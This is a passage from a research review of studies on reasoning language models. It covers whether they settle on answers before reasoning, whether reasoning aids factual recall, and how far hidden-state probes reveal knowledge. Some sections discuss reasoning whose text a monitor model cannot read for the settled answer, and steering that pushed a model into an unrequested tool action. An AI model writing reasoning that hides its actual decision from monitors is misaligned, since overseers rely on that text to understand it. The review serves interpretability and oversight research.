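Reasoning models can commit to a simple choice before they begin reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool or reply in words. Their probes predicted the choice before the first reasoning token, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. Steering flipped up to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark, while steering with a direction from an unrelated task flipped none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available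 tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, but the steered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

Two details weaken the case for pre-commitment here. Some prompts may list no tools, so the probe may partly be detecting whether the prompt lists any. Also, at the strongest setting on one benchmark, steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's choices when it reasoned and 29% when it didn't. If the reasoning only restated a decision already made, its presence should not double the effect. More likely, steering changes the reasoning text, which then influences the choice, or the longer output gives steering more tokens to act on.

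### When the prompt changes the answer

In the table, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 77.6% of the Anachronisms questions correctly without reasoning and 67.2% with it, a net loss of 52 questions out of 500. The probe, which read the hidden state before any reasoning was generated, predicted the answers given after reasoning with an AUROC of 0.988. If the reasoning text had turned right answers into wrong ones unpredictably, the probe should have missed many of the changes.

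The prompt is a likely explanation. To measure accuracy without reasoning, Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning from the four worked examples and told the model to give only its answer. The two accuracy figures therefore come from different prompts. The hidden state at the colon already reflects the prompt that asks for reasoning, so that request may have changed the answer before the model generated any text.

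The same argument applies to gains. Qwen 2.5 7B improved by 11.8 points on this task, and its AUROC rounds to 1.000. Much of the improvement may come from the worked examples in the prompt, but a researcher who compared only the two accuracies would attribute it to the reasoning.

This argument has one gap, because the AUROC would not detect a general shift towards one answer during the reasoning. It measures whether the probe scores questions answered "yes" above those answered "no", and ignores where the cutoff between them falls. Suppose the probe scores four questions 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the model would say "yes" to the top two if it answered immediately. If reasoning makes it more likely to say "yes", it may say "yes" to the top three. One answer has changed during the reasoning, but every "yes" still scores above every "no", so the AUROC is a perfect 1.

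Replacing the reasoning with dots comes closer to separating the two explanations, because it keeps the reasoning prompt and removes only the text. This changed 7 of this model's 50 answers (14%), so the text mattered little. But the model had answered all 50 questions correctly after reasoning, so the test excluded the errors in dispute.

The planted mistakes described earlier are evidence against this view, since they changed 62% of the same model's correct answers on this task. Contrary text can therefore change an early answer even when that answer is easy to read. Cox and colleagues accept this and describe the early answer as formed but open to being overridden. Their results don't show how often the model's own text contains mistakes strong enough to override it. Researchers could find out by taking the questions that the model gets right with the direct prompt and wrong after reasoning,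 then replacing the reasoning with dots. The prompt would have caused any errors that remain, and the reasoning text any that disappear.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tracked the answer throughout the chain of thought in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used attention probes, forced answers and a monitor. The monitor was a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the text so far and either named the answer the reasoning was heading for or reported no clear sign of one. When the probe or the forced answer predicts the final choice and the monitor can't, the written reasoning doesn't show how settled the answer is. The researchers call such reasoning performative, but stress that the word doesn't imply deception.

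On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the slope of each method's accuracy over the chain. For R1, the difference in slope between probe and monitor was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. Forced answers gave almost the same contrast, so it can't be an artefact of the probes, which had been trained only on MMLU. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

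Model size mattered too. The researchers ran the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate R1. Averaged over all points in the chain, the best probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A smaller model may have to reason through a question that R1 can answer from memory, so pre-commitment depends on how hard the question is for the particular model.

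R1 and GPT-OSS wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" less often when their answer appeared fixed from the start. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains (41%), the researchers' probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. Those chains contained 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 24% of its chains in the confident group. Backtracking therefore tends to go with real uncertainty, which would not be the case if all reasoning were a performance. Its timing within a chain was less informative. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow shifts in the probe's output, but this pattern disappeared or reversed in other combinations of model and test.

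The 41% is also a useful estimate of how often strict pre-commitment occurs in R1 on fairly easy questions. In the other chains, the answer was less certain at some point, and sometimes it changed. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted option B, then switched to C at step 38, where the chain mentions a difference between Python 2 and Python 3.

The probes could also end the reasoning early. In this test, the researchers stopped the chain once the probe was confident enough and took its reading as the answer. Boppana and colleagues report these results:

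| Measure | R1 on MMLU | GPT-OSS on MMLU | R1 on GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved | 67.7% | 61.3% | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy kept, relative to full reasoning | 96.7% | 94.9% | 100.8% | 98.2% |

Stopping early lowered accuracy slightly in three of the four cases and raised it by about one question in the fourth, R1 on GPQA Diamond. If models often abandoned right answers late in their reasoning, stopping early should have raised accuracy. So once the probe's confidence is high, further reasoning does little net harm and may help slightly, although some of the lost accuracy could come from probe errors.

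### Questions whose answer takes work

How often models commit to an answer before reasoning varies with the task. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports how often a model kept the same answer throughout when forced to answer before reasoning and again after every sentence of it. The ranges cover five models, one of them run at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed |
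|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 8–31% |

The study's headline figure is that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions. That average ignores brief changes and depends heavily on the mix of tasks, which included twice as many tool choices as mathematics problems. Mathematics problems alone would have given the opposite impression.

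The clearest counterexample to pre-commitment comes from arithmetic problems for which models compute the answer as they write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?, which the models solved almost perfectly when they wrote out the steps. The researchers trained probes to predict each letter's true value, always a single digit, from the models' hidden states. Across nine models, the best probes predicted A correctly 18% to 26% of the time before the reasoning began and 93% to 100% of the time once it was under way. Replacing hidden states in the written steps could change the final answer, but replacing those in the problem statement could not.

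Han and colleagues also found no sign of an early answer in a synthetic puzzle with several candidate answers. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles by reasoning, but a probe at the end of the prompt identified the final answer only 17.8% of the time, which is chance. The probe was still at chance halfway through the reasoning. A more sensitive probe might have detected an early answer, but these results don't suggest that the model started with one and reasoned to defend it.

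Between these extremes, a model can settle its answer partway through its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, selected chains in which reasoning had turned a wrong or missing answer into a confident right one. They forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. In GPT-OSS 20B, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, and it came after 43% to 68% of the chain's tokens. In a Gemma 4 model, it came after 13% to 23%.

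To test whether the later text still mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's chains for AIME problems. The answer stayed the same 61% of the time when they altered numbers up to the jump, and 95% of the time when they altered numbers after it. The model therefore settled on its answer partway through the reasoning. Because they kept only chains that ended in the right answer, they can't show how often a model settles on a right answer and later switches to a wrong one.

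### Errors that were there from the start

The view also predicts that most wrong answers are already wrong before the reasoning begins. The strongest evidence for this comes from forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. Most prompts included news articles. They made the model answer without reasoning by giving it an empty reasoning section.

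The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from a different news source. These figures indicate closer agreement than they appear to, because reasoned answers also disagree with each other. For a smaller model in the same family, only 66% of reasoned answers matched the most common answer to their question, even at the least random setting. The 32-billion-parameter model also stated nearly the same confidence with and without reasoning.

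When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. About two thirds of the forced answers were wrong, so the corrections alone would have raised accuracy by a little under 3 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, so reasoning may have lost the correct answer on about one question in a hundred, although the two figures come from slightly different measurements. Sarfati and colleagues then used the spread of the forced answers to decide which questions needed reasoning, which cut token use by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

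Forecasting may be an unusually favourable case for this view, because there is often little to work out, and more reasoning can't supply a missing fact about the future. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the right answer, and about 30% of the time otherwise.

Decisions about whether to refuse a harmful request also seem to form early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety? (2026)* reports that probes predicted refusal or compliance weakly through most of the prompt, but much better near its end. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. In every model, those changes reduced either harmful compliance or needless refusals, but not both.

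Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives a small example of a wrong start that reasoning rarely corrects. The question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. With reasoning on, it still recommended walking in at least 85% of runs under each of five prompts, although nine of its ten right answers came from runs with reasoning.

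Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to read the first model's choice just before the first model stated it. The second model answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs where the first model went on to recommend walking, and in 5 of the 6 where it recommended driving, compared with 17% on unrelated text. In those five driving runs, the first model may have begun with the wrong answer and corrected it through reasoning at the last moment. The second model could equally have been picking up something other than the answer.

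## The view that reasoning mostly brings knowledge out

Reasoning can help a language model recall a single fact, even when the question seems to require no reasoning. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. According to the third view, such cases are typical, reasoning retrieves stored facts far more often than it loses them, and researchers can trace the causes of the losses.

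The Pennington case comes from *Thinking to Recall* (2026) by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues. Gekhman also led the Volvo bus study described earlier. The team tested three hybrid models, which can run with reasoning switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Both modes use the same weights and so the same stored facts. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". The models had no access to search.

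A single answer per question would show only what a model usually says. To find out what it can reach, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ samples are right,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 right answers in 100, pass@1 is 10% and pass@5 is 42%.

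Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions. The gap between pass@k with and without reasoning often widened as $k$ grew, and reasoning nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. If reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should shrink with more samples, because the model would eventually produce those answers without reasoning too. The gains for a single answer were smaller. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

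The gains don't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and the researchers found no sign that the multi-step questions benefited more, though there were too few to rule it out. A more serious worry is that reasoning might just make the guesses more varied, which would also raise pass@k, especially on questions about years.

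### Facts that a model has stored but can't produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) address that worry in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted a fact as known if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, if the text says where Oasis first played, a reverse question might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

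The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. More varied guessing can't easily explain that difference. When the models reasoned, they also gave the right answer in a larger share of their attempts at the same question.

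Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. These are net gains, and the study's categories don't show the losses, because a fact counts as directly recalled if the model knows it without reasoning, even if the model gets it wrong after reasoning.

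Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also found that reasoning helps recall. When they forced three models to leave their reasoning empty, accuracy on two sets of factual questions fell by an average of 6.9 points. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. They then trained this model with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, which raised its accuracy with reasoning to 70.0%. The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer and didn't look better to a reader. Often the model just named the right answer sooner. On the much harder SimpleQA, its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

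### Room to compute, and facts that lead to other facts

Gekhman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. The simpler one is that extra tokens let the model do more computation, regardless of their content, because it runs through all its layers for each one. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

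Some of that rise could come from switching the reasoning mode on, so the researchers also tested the sentence without repeating it. Repeating it gave consistently better results. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and on SimpleQA-Verified results declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

Filler therefore brought single-answer accuracy surprisingly close to the 28% and 57% the model reached with real reasoning. The content of the reasoning mattered more over many samples, where filler never matched real reasoning.

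The other explanation is factual priming, in which writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Psychologists describe a similar effect in human memory, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. To test this explanation separately, Gekhman and colleagues used another model to extract the facts from each chain of thought. They removed facts that repeated the question or gave away the answer, then gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. The list recovered most of the gain in pass@k and clearly beat filler of similar length. It still beat filler after they removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all, so leaked answers can't explain the whole effect.

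For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

### When the related facts are false

Priming depends on facts the model writes itself, some of which are invented. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in 100 chains per question. They called a chain clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean chains ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

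These gaps overstate the harm, because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The checker was also told to mark a fact as false if it found no evidence for it, so it may have rejected true statements about obscure subjects.

To control for difficulty, the researchers compared clean and hallucinated chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate of the hallucinated chains against that of the clean ones and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, and they interpret a slope below 1 as a sign of harm. But some questions had as few as ten clean chains, and random error in the clean success rates would flatten the line even if invented facts were harmless.

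The gain from choosing better chains is a more useful guide to the size of the effect. The researchers calculated what accuracy Gemini 2.5 Flash would have if it used only certain chains for each question:

| Chains used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state facts, all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The total gain is 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions, of which excluding invented facts contributes 1.1 and 1.4. Question difficulty can't explain these gains, since each question is compared with itself. The gains somewhat understate the harm of an invented fact, because the middle row also includes clean chains. But they are much smaller than the original gaps of 15 and 39 points, so difficulty probably accounts for most of the original gaps. The method is also hard to use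 in practice, since a checker with web search could often look up the answer itself.

The researchers didn't insert any of the false facts, so these comparisons can't prove that the facts caused the errors. On other tasks, Cox and colleagues did plant mistakes, and they showed that false text can change an answer the model would otherwise get right.

If invented facts have the same effect, they explain how a model that stores a correct fact can still state a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, a model correctly answered Australia without reasoning. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Priming can account for both successes and failures, because a false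 statement about British territories makes "United Kingdom" easier to retrieve, just as a correct list of kings does for "Birendra". As in the krill case, nobody read the hidden states at the end, so this could be either overwriting or unused knowledge.

### How many right answers get lost

Wang and colleagues also counted gains and losses for five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all questions.

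| Model size | Right both times | Gained by reasoning | Lost by reasoning | Wrong both times | Gains per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 19.3 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 63.0 | 2.3 |
| 4B | 34.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 48.1 | 2.1 |
| 8B | 44.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 36.1 | 1.6 |
| 14B | 52.4 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 30.4 | 1.5 |
| 32B | 54.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 28.6 | 1.6 |

Gains outnumber losses at every size, as the view predicts, but the 8B model still lost about one in seven of the answers it had right without reasoning. On Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, its gains and losses were nearly equal, at 9.4% and 8.1%. The balance is less favourable than the one Ballon and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. A model can work out the answer to a science problem from information in the question, but it can't derive a fact it is unsure of.

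Some of these changes must be due to random sampling. When Wang and colleagues prepared training data for the 8B model, they sampled six direct and six reasoned answers to each of 76,523 TriviaQA questions. They kept questions on which direct answers were right at least 50 percentage points more often than reasoned ones, or reasoned answers at least 70 points more often than direct ones. Only 5,721 questions (7.5%) qualified, whereas 19.2% of the 8B model's answers in the table changed between right and wrong. Many of the changes, in both directions, would therefore probably not recur consistently if the answers were sampled again.

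Their training method prevents some of these losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares a model's reasoned attempts with one another. Wang and colleagues added direct answers to the comparison, so a wrong reasoned answer scores worse when the direct answer is right. Across six sets of factual questions, this raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 22.8% to 25.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 23.3%. It also reduced the share of correct direct answers that became wrong after reasoning.

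On easy questions, losses are hard to find. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3 with and without reasoning on 1,327 simple questions from 72 fields. Reasoning changed average accuracy by +3.7 points for the 1.7B model, +0.9 for 8B, +0.4 for 14B, −0.1 for 32B and +0.2 for 235B. The largest drop for any type of answer was 1.1 points, for the 235B model on multiple-choice questions. They conclude that there is limited evidence that reasoning significantly harms accuracy, although it wasted a lot of time.

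How they chose questions partly explains this. They kept a question only if another model, Llama 4 Maverick, answered it correctly in all eight attempts. That removes most questions a model would be unsure about, and Wang and colleagues found that reasoning was most likely to drift on those questions.

Clear losses occur even on these questions. Aggarwal and colleagues generated 128 responses per model to find questions where reasoning reliably made the answer worse. In one case, a model was asked who sang "Thank U, Next". It named Ariana Grande several times, but also invented a Lady Gaga song with the same title and answered Lady Gaga. In another case, a model correctly reasoned that Russia has 11 time zones, but also wrote that a 2014 reform had cut the number to 9, when the reform had actually restored it to 11. The model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was 11, but gave 9 in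 its final response.

### Longer reasoning and false answers

Most of this evidence compares some reasoning with none. To test whether longer reasoning helps further, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models three sets of factual questions without search. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and several gave many more false answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered falsely rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For GPT-OSS-20B, the increase was 25 points.

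Most of these extra errors did not replace correct answers. The prompt told most of the models to answer only when they were sure. Longer reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more willing to guess, and 95% of its new false answers on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined to answer with less reasoning.

A model's willingness to answer also complicates comparisons of accuracy with and without reasoning. In the same study, switching reasoning on raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA from 12.6% to 22.4%, but false answers also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%. Without reasoning, the model had declined to answer more than half the questions, so part of its apparent gain in recall may come from answering more often. Answering more often can't explain GPT-5's results, because its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% while false answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell slightly, from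 3.8% to 3.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a pattern like confirmation bias in GPT-OSS-20B. In one example, the model first suggested that an event happened "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. They report that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through short reasoning and 17.2% of the way through long reasoning, and take this as further evidence of the bias. The invented details are better evidence, because the long reasoning was more than eight times as long, so its wrong answers probably appeared after more tokens.

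There is also a mathematical limit on what reasoning can recover. Let $A$ be the right answer to question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final answer. If the model has no outside source of information, then

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model had already stored. Suppose a fact has 1,000 equally likely answers and the model has stored nothing about it. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives an error rate of at least 90% however long the model reasons, and pure guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

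This limit is compatible with the view that reasoning retrieves knowledge, because a model can't retrieve knowledge it doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the limit with GPT-5 mini on questions that require obscure information. When the model could search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

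## Whether a successful probe shows that the model knows the answer

Suppose a probe picks out the right answer from a model's hidden states, and the model then states a wrong one. It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the answer. That conclusion depends on four claims:

- The probe finds the correct answer on new questions far more often than chance would allow.
- The hidden states contain the answer, so the probe isn't working it out for itself.
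- The model represents it as the answer to the question, and not just as one possibility among several.
- The model therefore lost knowledge, or failed to use it, when it gave the wrong answer.

A study can establish that the probe succeeds and still leave the other claims open.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The study with the Volvo bus, *Inside-Out*, gives a precise definition of knowledge. For one question, Gekhman and colleagues take every pair made up of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $b$. They then measure how often a scoring method $S$ ranks the right one higher:

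$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(a) > S(b)\big],$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. Knowledge in this sense always depends on how someone scores the answers.

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score is the linear probe's rating of a proposed answer, as in the Volvo case. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than the best external score.

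They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe beat the external scores for every model and every type of question. Its average $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

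The "True" question, which asks the model to check an answer, was always the best external score. In the Volvo case, it ranked five of the eight pairs correctly, compared with three for the probability of writing the answer. Asking models to check an answer can therefore reveal some of the knowledge they rarely write down, and only the rest counts as hidden.

On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had given no right answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned this one a probability below 1%. That is about one in eight of the 56% of questions on which the models gave no right answer. If a question has 20 different wrong candidates, a random ranking puts the right one first about one time in 21, so luck is unlikely to explain all of these cases.

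The probe still often failed to score a right answer highest. At least one of the 1,000 samples was right on 44.3% of the questions, but the sample that the probe scored highest was right on only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's ordinary answer. $K$ can be high even when the top-scoring answer is wrong. If the only right answer scores above 19 of 20 wrong ones, $K$ is 0.95, but the remaining wrong answer still scores highest.

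These results are good evidence that hidden states carry information about the right answer that doesn't appear in the output. But they concern recognising an answer, and the models didn't reason before answering.

### Whether the probe works out the answer itself

A hidden state also contains information about the question, and a probe might use that to compute the answer itself. This is a more serious concern when the answer follows from the question, as in a sum, than when the answer is a fact. A probe trained on other questions could not have learned who makes the Volvo B58, so that information has to come from the model.

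In the addition study, Sun and colleagues argued that their probes weren't adding, because at an early layer the probes could recover the two numbers but not their sum. This is reasonable evidence, but deeper layers might hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to combine. The first digit of the sum is also an easy target. If two three-digit numbers begin with 3 and 4, their sum must begin with 7 or 8. A probe could therefore do well by refining a rough estimate of the sum, as the researchers suspect.

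The signal carried over to written reasoning. Probes trained on bare sums were more than 80% accurate at detecting wrong steps in chains of thought for word problems. When the researchers had the model redo the steps that the probes flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. Most of the wrong steps stayed wrong, so flagging an error usually didn't lead the model to the right number.

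A more general check comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The hidden states can't contain these tags as a property of language, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define

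$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the random task}.$$

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the network could have memorised most of what it needed. This is a main reason researchers prefer linear probes, even though a more complex probe might find more information.

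A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its score on the random tags was also about six points higher on the first layer, so memorising was easier there. A comparison of probes before and after reasoning could mislead in the same way, because a higher score at one point may only mean that the hidden states there are easier to memorise from.

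Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they create an artificial task, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that scores on the random task drop substantially when the hidden states come from a model with random weights. Those scores therefore depend on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe used the property they care about or something unrelated.

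The control also works differently for questions that appear only once. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's tag in training and use it in the test. If each question has its own random label, nothing learned in training helps with a new question, and even a very powerful probe will score near chance. Boppana and colleagues' near-chance result with random labels may therefore be weak evidence of whether their attention probe could solve the questions. Better evidence that it could not is that MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a small probe trained on fewer than 5,000 questions could hardly have learned the facts needed to answer new ones.

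### What else a probe can pick up

A probe may detect something that is really in the hidden states but isn't what the researchers meant to measure. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. Abductive reasoning means inferring the best explanation for some observations. They used 250 questions of each kind, with each kind drawn from a different benchmark. A linear probe classified the three kinds with 100% accuracy.

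The benchmarks also differ in style and vocabulary, and one offers two options instead of four. The researchers therefore removed everything in the hidden states that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. This was unavoidable because each kind of reasoning matched one benchmark exactly, so removing information about the benchmark also removed information about the label. These data therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, and the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the same reasoning for all three.

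The same problem can affect probes for the right answer. The probe that Park and colleagues trained had its large advantage over the model on TruthfulQA, where the questions invite popular misconceptions. It could therefore have learned from the answer key to give the most tempting option a lower score. That rule would help on new questions from the same test even if the model did not reliably represent the individual facts.

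Suppose the hidden states support a wrong option with a strength of 60 and the right one with a strength of 40. The model picks the wrong option, while a probe that has learned to give less weight to tempting options picks the right one. The hidden states contain the right answer in some sense, but they represent it as less likely than the wrong one. The model's error is then a bad judgment rather than the loss of a correct answer.

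Probes that predict whether a chain of thought ended correctly face a different rival explanation, which is that they pick up clues also present in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on hard mathematics problems for both a 4-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states therefore added little predictive information beyond those features.

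The researchers also sampled new continuations from many points along each wrong chain. In some chains, continuations from every tested point could still reach the right answer. In others, continuations could reach it at first, but almost all failed after one particular step. These are the chains in which the reasoning most plausibly caused the wrong answer, and the probe was bad at recognising them as wrong. For the larger model, it rated 81% of them as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the chains that stayed recoverable.

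A probe with a different training setup reversed this pattern on the same hidden states. The original probe scored a randomly chosen chain with a fatal step above a randomly chosen recoverable chain 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the other probe. The probes differed in their labels and in several other ways, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Whatever the cause, neither probe's output should be treated as the model's own estimate of its chances of success.

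### When a probe stops working

When a probe works before the reasoning and fails after it, the answer may still be there in another place or another form. Researchers have to rule this out before concluding that the reasoning erased the answer.

A probe can fail or succeed depending only on which tokens it reads. On DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning chains, Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes did little better than guessing, while their attention probe usually found the model's final answer. If they had used only single-token probes, they would have concluded that the hidden states barely contained that answer.

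Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Search for Truth from Reasoning* when they tried to predict partway through a chain whether it would end correctly. Linear probes were right about 55% of the time at arbitrary tokens and more than 69% at the ends of sentences. They then grouped sentences with similar hidden states into clusters, which they think correspond to activities such as planning or recalling a fact. With a separate probe for each cluster, accuracy rose to about 78%. Some of that last gain could come from clusters in which most chains end the same way, because a probe can do well there by always predicting the usual outcome.

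A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a different form from the one the probe is designed to detect. In the addition study, a probe that treated the digit as a quantity along a straight line failed at every layer. A probe that treated it as an angle did about as well as a small neural network, because the digits are arranged roughly in a circle in deep layers.

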